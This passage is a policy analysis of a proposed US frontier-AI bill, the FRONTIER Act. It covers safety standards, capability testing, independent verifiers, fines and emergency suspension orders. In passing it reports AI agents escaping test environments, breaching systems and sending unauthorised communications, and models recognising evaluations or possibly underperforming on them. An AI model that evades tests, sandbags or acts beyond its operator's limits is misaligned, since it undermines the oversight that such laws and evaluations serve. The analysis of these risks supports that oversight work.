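The missing pass mark is therefore a problem for all five clauses, but it could be fixed. NIST's security catalogue also leaves many values blank, such as how many failed logins should lock an account, and FedRAMP fills in some of them. Congress or an agency could do the same for the RMF by setting the tolerance for a short list of catastrophic risks, while leaving the process to the RMF.

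A process has some value even without a limit. The developer in the example would have a document showing that its executives chose 30% before the test, and an auditor, regulator or court could question that choice. But there is little evidence that the RMF reduces harm. When NIST published version 1.0, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

A second difficulty is that the RMF is written for all kinds of organizations and lets each choose which of its 72 outcomes to pursue, so it is unclear what "substantial compliance" means. A company that pursues 60 of them might have skipped the 12 that matter most for a frontier model. NIST usually handles this with a profile, and it could write one for catastrophic risk that specified which outcomes a frontier developer must pursue and how. Until it does, the RMF fits better in laws about ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring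 and lending, than in a frontier safety statute.

A law that refers to a changing document also gives whoever revises that document some control over what the law means. The Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of the generative AI profile, so if NIST deleted a risk from the profile, the defence would change without a vote in Texas. The White House can direct such edits, as the 2025 instruction to remove certain topics shows.

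For Congress, the constitutional risk is probably modest. Congress may delegate power if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a lenient test that the Supreme Court applied again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Court allowed Congress to apply state criminal laws on federal land, including any later changes the states made to them. The stronger objection is that NIST can revise voluntary guidance without publishing a draft and considering comments, steps an agency normally has to take before issuing a binding rule.

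A drafter can avoid most of the trouble by naming a fixed version of the framework and letting an official adopt later versions by regulation. Companies would also need time to adjust to each new version. Ohio's 2018 data security law, which gives a legal defence to companies that follow recognised cybersecurity frameworks, including NIST's, allows them a year to conform after a framework is revised.

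### Minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to explain how its own safety framework incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The text does not rely on the RMF, and its provisions on safety frameworks do not name NIST. This requirement is close to a bare reference. The RMF would presumably qualify, but so would an international standard or a practice common among the leading developers. If those developers all adopted the same weak practice, it might count as widely accepted.

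The bill instead relies mainly on the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. These would have to go through public notice and comment before the 180-day deadline, and the Under Secretary would review them every year. They must cover every item on the bill's list, but the Under Secretary could add to it, for example by requiring developers to describe their safeguards.

It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could limit risk directly, for example by prohibiting release when more than 20% of novices complete the laboratory task. The bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that the developer chooses them. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking power as narrow. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a developer would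 have a good chance of defeating such a rule. If Congress wants the Under Secretary to have this power, it should say so:

> The regulations may set a level of catastrophic risk above which a developer may not deploy or internally use a frontier model.

That sentence would turn a disclosure rule into a capability rule, so Congress should debate it openly instead of leaving an agency to infer that it has the power.

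According to the bill's summary, developers' frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but section 4(a), which sets out what a framework must satisfy, does not mention them. Because the penalty clause in section 4 applies to violations of "this section", a developer whose framework met the list in section 4(a) but broke the regulations could argue that it owed no penalty. Adding "and the regulations under section 3(b)" to section 4(a) would close this gap.

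The deadline is also tight. NIST took about two years to develop the RMF, but the Under Secretary would have six months to write these requirements, along with separate rules on licensing outside assessors and on which changes to models and frameworks count as significant. If the requirements came late, developers would still have to publish frameworks within a year, with no federal minimum to meet. A specific version of an existing NIST document could serve as a fallback until the regulations were ready.

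### Standards from CAISI

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests advanced models, could supply much of the content for those regulations. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence this autumn, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices address frontier risk much more directly than anything in the RMF. They include expecting AI agents to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses, building ways to shut agents down quickly, and notifying the government and coordinating with affected parties after an incident. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the work built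 on a workshop held in May, about five months before publication.

The document also defines a control incident, which the FRONTIER Act does not. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal fits this definition much more clearly than it fits the bill's undefined "loss of control". The false tip to the Philadelphia police might fit too, since National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, a definition that could help the sponsors of the November revision.

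The definition would need some revision before it went into a statute. It excludes cases in which an attacker's hidden instructions cause the agent's behaviour, and a reporting law should probably cover those too.

In November, CAISI published a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The laboratory test in the example measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. Agreed methods for measuring uplift would make it easier to compare one developer's 25% with another's.

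Even with better measurement, someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. The October practices leave that kind of judgement to the company, which is to start or resume work only when its leadership is satisfied with a risk assessment.

Relying on CAISI calls for caution because it is small, works closely with the companies whose models it tests, and answers to the same administration that ordered the edits to the RMF. NIST's influence also depends partly on companies' willingness to share information with a body that doesn't punish them.

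Federal computer security offers a way to divide the work. NIST develops the standards for most civilian government systems, and the Secretary of Commerce can make them compulsory. The FRONTIER Act could follow this model, with CAISI drafting technical standards and the Under Secretary adopting them by regulation. To make political interference more visible, Congress could put the duty to explain departures on the official:

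> The Under Secretary shall base the minimum requirements on standards that the Center develops, and shall publish the reasons for any departure from them.

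## Testing dangerous capabilities and verifying developers' claims

Standards only help if someone checks models against them. Under a capability rule, the law names a danger and sets a threshold, somebody tests the model, and the result determines what the developer must do. A rule about hacking could work like this:

1. Congress names the danger, which is a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help.
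2. An agency sets the threshold. A model crosses it by succeeding in at least half of its attempts on a simulated network that the agency has approved, with a computing budget of $200 per attempt.
3. A tester runs the attempts with the model's safeguards switched off and reports the results.
4. If the model crosses the threshold, its developer may not release it until a reviewer confirms that the safeguards would stop customers from using it to hack.

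The figures in step 2 are hypothetical, but a British test from December 2026 shows how much they matter.

### A hacking test and its results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had separate sections for corporate systems, administration and research, with protections such as encrypted internal traffic, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials. Its goal was to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's administrator. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, this one had no deliberately planted route to the target.

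AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the UK's hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

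The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Under the hypothetical rule, GPT-6.2 Astra would cross the threshold because at least six of its 12 runs cost less than $200, but GPT-6 Astra would not, because at least six of its 11 runs cost $429 or more. With a $500 budget, both models would cross the threshold. Both can break into the network, so the agency's choice of budget alone would decide whether the law treated GPT-6 Astra as dangerous.

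In some ways the test was easier than a real attack. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British companies.

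The centre also expects open-weight models to reach similar hacking ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests these models trail the best ones by four to six months. Holding back one American model would therefore give defenders some time to prepare, but would only briefly keep the ability from attackers.

AISI found in 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A fivefold increase could mean going from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so a statute that refers to "material" help should specify whether it means the size of the increase, the final success rate or both.

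### Why test results can mislead

Testers try to bring out everything a model can do, which they call elicitation. A model may fail only because the tester gave it poor tools, too little computing or too few attempts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its result "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' performance.

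Failures are especially hard to interpret when a test includes few attempts. If a model has a 25% chance of success on each attempt, about one in every 18 tests of ten attempts would show no successes. A regulator who saw that result might conclude that the model was safe, even though an attacker who tried 100 times would expect 25 successes.

Models can also recognise tests. METR's *Notes* summarise a November study of 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests, which check how a model chooses to behave. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This matters most for rules on loss of control. If a model behaves well because it recognises a trap, the test is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, although the METR study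 doesn't show that models do this.

Tests also become outdated quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026, two models had nearly perfect scores on the longest tasks in one AISI test suite. AISI said that without its limit on how much text the models could process, they would succeed too often for it to reliably estimate their ability.

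METR reported the same difficulty with AI research skills in a November paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In May, Help Net Security reported METR's estimate that AI's software-engineering ability had been doubling roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would grow about 2.3-fold in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy.

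Tests can also overstate how well a model performs. METR found in March that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known programming test.

The law can't remove these problems, but it should let the agency replace a test without going back to Congress and specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. One option is to treat the model as having the dangerous ability until the developer shows otherwise. This would hold back some harmless models, so it makes most sense for a short list of severe dangers.

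Testing can cause harm, because the tester switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to attack something. AISI ran the Zero Energy test without an internet connection. Because models have escaped their test environments, a law that requires companies to run such tests should also require them to contain the models.

### Testing by developers

Developers are better placed than any outside body to test early, because they have the unreleased models, the engineers who built them and the computing power. They can also test during training, before staff begin relying on a model.

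But the developer also stands to lose from a bad result, so it may be tempted to choose an easy test, give up too soon on eliciting an ability, or interpret its own threshold in its favor. The law could reduce this temptation by requiring developers to report their testing budgets, tools and number of attempts along with their scores. Someone outside the company would still need to repeat some of the tests.

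### Testing by the government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers would share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners got access, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains. Thirty days is enough to run an existing test like Zero Energy, which took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15 hours per run, but not enough to build a new test.

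Developers can decline to take part in the voluntary process, but it is not the only way the government reviews models. An export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 ten days later.

OpenAI's June proposal would make CAISI evaluation mandatory once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes. It could not block the release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

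This argument has some force, because few companies would want to publish a government warning about biological weapons alongside their reasons for ignoring it, and the warning would be powerful evidence in a later lawsuit. The approach also avoids giving one official control over every release. Khan objects that neither publicity nor liability can undo a catastrophe. If the developer ignored the warning, only some other power, such as an emergency order, could stop the release.

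The weakest part of the proposal is its deadline, since a developer could release the model if CAISI hadn't finished testing it by then. Suppose the limit is 30 days, and CAISI can run two evaluations at once, each taking three weeks. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI would finish two evaluations by day 21, two more by day 42 and the last by day 63. Three of the five models could reach the public before CAISI had finished testing them. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

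One argument for government testers is that there are few frontier developers to test. Khan counts roughly five, whereas FedRAMP uses private assessors because there are too many cloud services for officials to check. Government testers also don't depend on a developer's fees and can work closer to classified information about weapons. But the number of evaluations could grow quickly as companies release more versions and use more models internally, so Khan considers a mix of government and private assessors reasonable.

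CAISI would have to hire people who know how frontier models work, and most of them work for the companies it would be testing. Khan recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's proposal does not include. CAISI would also need clearances and data-sharing arrangements to use other agencies' classified material, and these do not exist yet.

### What a private review looks like

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a useful example of private verification. Anthropic has said it will tighten security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August the company said its models had not reached that point, and invited METR to check, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

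METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, training data and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. By simple arithmetic, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of Anthropic's threshold, but the range extends well above and below it. Better access might not settle a case this close, so the law has to specify who decides.

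The review also shows the value of seeing unreleased models. Anthropic's estimate in its Haiku 5.5 report was 1.7 times, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models.

However, the public could not check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details could help competitors move faster. An official who received the full report could at least judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

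### Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give such reviews a legal basis by requiring very large developers to hire independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO would assess a developer's safeguards, internal policies and monitoring, covering both internal use and public release. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, subject to narrow security rules. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limits on its access.

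The schedule below assumes that the developer receives a report on 1 March and that everyone uses all the time the bill allows.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It must produce one at least every six months. |
| 15 March (day 14) | The developer tells the IVO in writing how it will carry out the recommended changes. |
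| 22 March (day 21) | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. |
| 31 March (day 30) | The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including that opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. |

If the IVO finds at any point in the cycle that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

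Shorter deadlines apply when circumstances change between reports. If an IVO decides that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds, it has seven days to submit a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has seven more to assess the reply. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident.

Under this schedule, the developer must publish the IVO's report but not the IVO's later opinion on the developer's response. Suppose the March report recommends a stronger filter for questions about pathogens, the developer promises a cheaper one, and the IVO calls that inadequate. The Under Secretary would know by 31 March, but the public might see only the recommendation and assume that the developer had followed it. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to publish the opinion too.

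### How verification differs from the annual audit

Very large developers would also have to undergo the annual audit that the bill requires of all large developers. The two reviews would examine many of the same records, but for different purposes.

| | Annual audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must arrange it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
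| Who may do it | A competent third party, with no licence needed | A federally licensed organisation |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| When the duty starts | One year after enactment | One year after the Under Secretary licenses an IVO with capacity |

Both start dates are later for a company that first qualifies after the law is in force.

In the earlier example, a company sets a limit of 50% for novices' success on a hazardous laboratory task, then releases a model that raises their success rate to 25%. An auditor should find that the company followed its framework. An IVO could find that the 50% limit was far too high. A large developer below the top tier would face only the audit, so nobody outside the government would have a legal duty to question the limit.

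Audits can still reveal that a company skipped promised tests, which outsiders would struggle to discover. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

### The shortage of verifiers

As ARI warns, there is no independent private market for this work yet. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had only about 30 people when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* profiled it. Its review at Anthropic took 11 weeks and mainly addressed one question. Reviewing five developers this way twice a year would take 110 weeks of work, more than two teams could do in a year, and would not cover biological or cyber risks.

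The July bill allows time for verifiers to appear. If it became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If the first suitable IVO got its licence on 1 April 2028, existing very large developers would have until 1 April 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first reports might not arrive until that autumn, more than two years after enactment.

The trigger could also cause problems. The clock starts for every very large developer once the Under Secretary licenses a single IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". One small organisation able to take one client would be enough to start it, and if no organisation qualified, it would never start.

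The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence, which would identify a shortage but not solve it. A more reliable design would have CAISI carry out the assessments until enough IVOs had licences, then hand the work over gradually, as ARI proposes. CAISI would need more staff first, but assessments would not have to wait for a market of verifiers to form.

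### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under the July bill, each developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay its fees. With five possible clients, an IVO could lose a large part of its income if one left. Section 5 does not stop a developer from switching, so a strict IVO would risk losing work to a lenient one.

For the annual audit, section 4 bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. Section 5 doesn't repeat those bans for IVOs. It leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, whose rules must ensure adequate independence from the AI industry. Copying the two bans into section 5 would guarantee at least those protections.

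Trahan's November revision goes further by having the government assign evaluators. Developers could then no longer shop for a lenient evaluator, and evaluators could report bad results without losing a client. Assignment would not settle who pays. The cleanest arrangement would have developers pay fees to the government, which would pay the evaluators.

Fathom supports licensed verifiers largely because competing organisations can keep improving their methods. If the government assigned evaluators to companies, evaluators with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. The government could limit this problem by assigning more work to evaluators whose findings held up when others repeated their tests. It would also need rules to stop officials from sending a favoured company to a lenient evaluator or a disfavoured one to a hostile evaluator.

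The rules on independence would need some flexibility. METR takes no money from the major AI companies, but it accepts free computing credits from them. Testing a frontier model is expensive, so a ban on all such support could exclude experienced evaluators. It would be safer to have the government supply the computing, or to make developers provide it on fixed terms.

### Immunity and licence revocation

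The July bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its statutory duties and followed the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

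IVOs probably need some protection from liability. If a small IVO had a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion, its expected cost would be $10 million a year, and having to pay would bankrupt it. Few organisations would enter the market on those terms. Victims could still sue the developer, because the immunity covers only the IVO.

But the clause covers more than honest mistakes. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes property damage above $1 billion, while the exception to immunity covers only death and injury. If an IVO knowingly approved an unsafe model that then shut down a power grid, the businesses that lost money could not sue the IVO. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but its civil penalties for breaking section 5 apply only to developers. Congress could keep immunity for reasonable mistakes, remove it for reckless or knowing misconduct,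 and cap damages at a multiple of the IVO's fee.

The main discipline on IVOs would be the threat of losing their licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if, for example:

- the IVO's plan for assessing models was materially misleading, or the IVO seriously departed from it;
- the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- a model it had verified did not reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

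An IVO can keep its licence in the last case if it identified the problem and recommended adequate changes that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a reason to report every serious weakness, which should counter some of the pressure to please a client.

Revocation works only if somebody notices bad work, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal it. If the models a lax IVO approved carried a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about an 82% chance of a decade without one. The Under Secretary should therefore use the power to order extra assessments and have a different IVO repeat a sample of tests every year. That requires at least two capable IVOs. Revoking a licence would also be hard if it left only one organisation to check every developer.

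### The White House accord's outside auditors

Some companies are due to hire outside auditors before Congress acts. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for this work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December. They have until 31 January to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies settle some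 of the standards they are supposed to check.

The accord seems to have no legal force, and the administration has not given its AI task force a role in enforcing it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* The announced milestones don't include a date for publishing an audit. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, it would have to publish a redacted audit report and could be fined for not doing so.

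Even so, the accord could help a later statute by giving auditors paid work and experience with frontier models. The same firms may then apply for IVO licences while holding recent contracts with the companies they would assess. Disqualifying them all could leave almost nobody to do the assessments. The licensing rules could instead bar each firm only from assessing developers that had paid it in the previous two years.

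## Penalties, corrective orders and emergency suspension

A company that ignores the White House accord risks little more than bad press. The July text of the FRONTIER Act goes further. It fines developers that break its reporting and verification rules and lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that threatens a catastrophe, but it provides very little between these two extremes.

### Fines

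California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would set higher penalties than SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

| Breach | Maximum civil fine | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: frameworks, model reports, audits, incident reports | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in |
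| FRONTIER Act: failing to register | $10,000 a day | Same |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developers' verification duties | $1 million per violation per day | Same |
| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | US attorney general |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | California attorney general |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | – |

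The daily rule makes the federal fines much larger than California's, because SB 53 doesn't count each day as a new violation. A company that reported an incident 90 days late could be fined up to $90 million under the federal rule.

Even so, $90 million is not much for the biggest developers. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). That is $137 million a day, so a $1 million fine would equal about ten minutes of revenue. A developer that had just entered the large tier, with $50 million in revenue over three years, takes in about $46,000 a day, so the same fine would equal about 22 days of its revenue.

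A cap tied to revenue would fit both companies better. The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, 3% is $1.5 billion, more than four years of fines at the federal daily maximum. Congress should also list the factors a court must weigh in setting the amount. The FRONTIER Act sets only a maximum, whereas SB 53 ties the fine to the severity of the violation.

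An unregistered company risks much more than the registration fine, which comes to only $3.65 million a year. The bill prohibits a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current filing, and it lets an attorney general seek an injunction to enforce section 4. A court could therefore order a company to stop running its models because it had not filed. That would be odd in a bill that otherwise reserves suspension for emergencies, and Congress could avoid it by limiting the injunction to an order to file.

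### Who may sue

Under the July bill, only a court could impose fines, not the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The US attorney general would have to bring the suit, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive developers' reports. The bill gives members of the public no right to sue a developer for breaking its rules.

State officials would have to notify the federal government before filing suit, or at the same time if earlier notice was not feasible. The US attorney general could join the case and appeal the result. A Justice Department suit over the same violations would take priority.

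Suppose Colorado's attorney general sues a developer in May for failing to publish a safety framework. In June the Justice Department files its own suit over the same failure, and Colorado's case stops. If the department then drops its suit without a binding resolution on the merits, Colorado can continue. But if the department settles for $100,000 and the court enters a judgment, Colorado's case is probably over. An administration friendly to the industry could use such a settlement to protect a company. To prevent this, Congress could let states object to a settlement, or require a judge to find it adequate.

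State enforcement matters more after the November elections. Democrats won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, as Lau and colleagues report, while the Justice Department still answers to a president who prefers self-policing. Companies may worry instead that 50 officials will apply one federal law differently. The July text does not settle whether two states could each collect a fine for the same violation.

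It also has a cross-reference error. The clause in section 4 that bars states from suing after the Justice Department has sued mistakenly cites the subparagraph authorising state suits as the basis for the federal suit. The matching clause in section 5 has the right reference.

Officials also need a way to find violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill gives the government no power to subpoena documents or investigate an incident. The Under Secretary could ask for the records behind a verifier's report on a very large developer, but for other developers the government would depend mostly on what they chose to report. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

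*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also cites a cautionary example from cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022, investigated a major intrusion into Microsoft's email systems, but it had no subpoena power and had not been created by statute. The next administration dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American telephone networks. An investigative power written into the statute would be harder to remove.

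The bill appropriates no money for the Under Secretary's office, and its fees cover only the cost of registration. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's many jobs, including licensing verifiers, reviewing every incident report and advising on emergency orders.

### How an emergency order would run

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose a verifier finds that a company's newest model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus and that the model's filter often fails. The verifier refers the case to the Secretary, who acts on 1 March.

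- 1 March: The Secretary serves a provisional order that ends public access and limits internal use to the staff repairing the filter. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. Here the Secretary decides there is no time, gives written reasons, and must offer that chance promptly afterwards. The order takes effect at once.
- 4 March: By this date, four congressional committees must have a copy.
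- 11 March: The company's ten days to request a hearing run out, and it applies on the last day.
- 10 April: The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the company the information behind it.
- 14 April: The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order. The provisional order would have lapsed the next day, after 45 days, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force.
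- 24 April: If the company sued on 14 April, the federal district court in Washington must have set a schedule by now. The final order stays in force unless the court suspends it.
- 13 July: The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding on the current facts each time.

The company can end this early by fixing the filter. If it applies on 20 March to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer by 3 April and must lift the order if the company has met the conditions written into it.

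Otherwise, the model could be off the market for 134 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. If the model earned $20 million a day, the company would lose $880 million before a court could consider whether the order was lawful. Defying the order would cost $10 million a day, half of what the model earned. The stronger deterrents are a court injunction and the criminal penalty for wilful violations, which is up to ten years in prison.

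A Secretary could also avoid that court review by letting a provisional order lapse, because the bill bars courts from reviewing one until a final order exists, except on constitutional grounds. If the order lapsed on 15 April, the company would have had no ordinary way to challenge it, despite losing six weeks of sales. The Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, but a single order at the time of a product launch could do a lot of damage. Letting a judge review any provisional order after, say, 14 days would close this gap.

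### Models derived from the restricted one

An order would achieve little if the company could sell a close copy of the restricted model, so by default it covers any model made by modifying that model's weights, such as by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. It also covers any model that a developer trains largely on the restricted model's outputs, but only if the new model is developed after the order.

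Suppose the company in the example fine-tuned a version of its large model for hospitals last autumn. The order covers that version automatically. In January the company also distilled the large model into a small one, using 2 × 10^25 operations. The order does not cover the small model, because it existed before 1 March. The Secretary probably couldn't add it either, because the power to name models applies to frontier models and this one is below 10^26 operations. If the company had made the same small model in April, the order would cover it.

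The danger is the same in both cases, so the date should not matter. Congress could also apply the rule to earlier models. The Secretary could still exempt harmless ones, because the bill allows an order to depart from the default.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and works with them. An unconnected laboratory that had collected the model's answers could therefore keep training on them.

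### The clause that makes this the only route

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives no reason for this rule. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* guesses that Congress wants to take back some control from the executive branch. The timing fits that guess, since the sponsors introduced the bill six weeks after the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 with no published criteria and no hearing. A more recent event also seems to have prompted the emergency power. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face during an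 internal test. In the announcement from Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited an escape from a developer's test environment that week.

Congress can probably limit the President in this way. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Justice Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when the President acts against the will of Congress.

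The clause may still be easy to get around because it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the official's reason. An administration could instead say it feared a foreign government would obtain the model, and the company would have to prove otherwise. The clause also protects only frontier models, so it would not have helped Anthropic if Fable 5, like most of the company's 2026 models, was below the compute threshold.

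It could also hinder the response to an emergency. If a model were attacking hospitals, the FBI might want to shut down the servers it ran on, and the developer could argue that only the Commerce Secretary had that power. The bill has no rules for coordinating with the FBI, the Pentagon or the government's cybersecurity agency. An exception for officials acting under a warrant, or for the first 72 hours of an attack, would prevent that argument.

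### Acting too late or for political reasons

Critics object that the July bill can stop a model only when disaster is close. The only mandatory step towards an order is a verifier's referral, and that requirement covers only the largest developers, roughly five companies. The Secretary may ignore the referral, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts usually will not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The Secretary's twice-yearly report to Congress would list the orders issued, but it would not have to mention referrals that did not lead to one. Requiring a written answer to each referral within a week would at least create a record.

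The bill leaves unclear how close a disaster must be before the Secretary can issue an order. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of mass harm. Read literally, any such risk that exists today is "present", even if the harm might be years away, so the Secretary could act early and often. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and allow an order only when harm was near.

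The literal reading would worry people who fear political misuse, because it would let one political appointee shut down a company's main product, choose the officer who hears the company's objections, and overrule the Under Secretary. House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a chip-smuggling case, according to Lau and colleagues. A spokesman says the department followed proper procedure.

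Congress might once have given the power to a commission whose members the president could not fire at will, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the Supreme Court ended such protections in June 2026. That leaves the courts as the main check, which strengthens the case for having them review provisional orders earlier.

It would also help if Congress defined a risk as imminent when slower legal steps could not prevent the harm in time, but that definition works only if the law includes some slower steps.

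### What stopping a model involves

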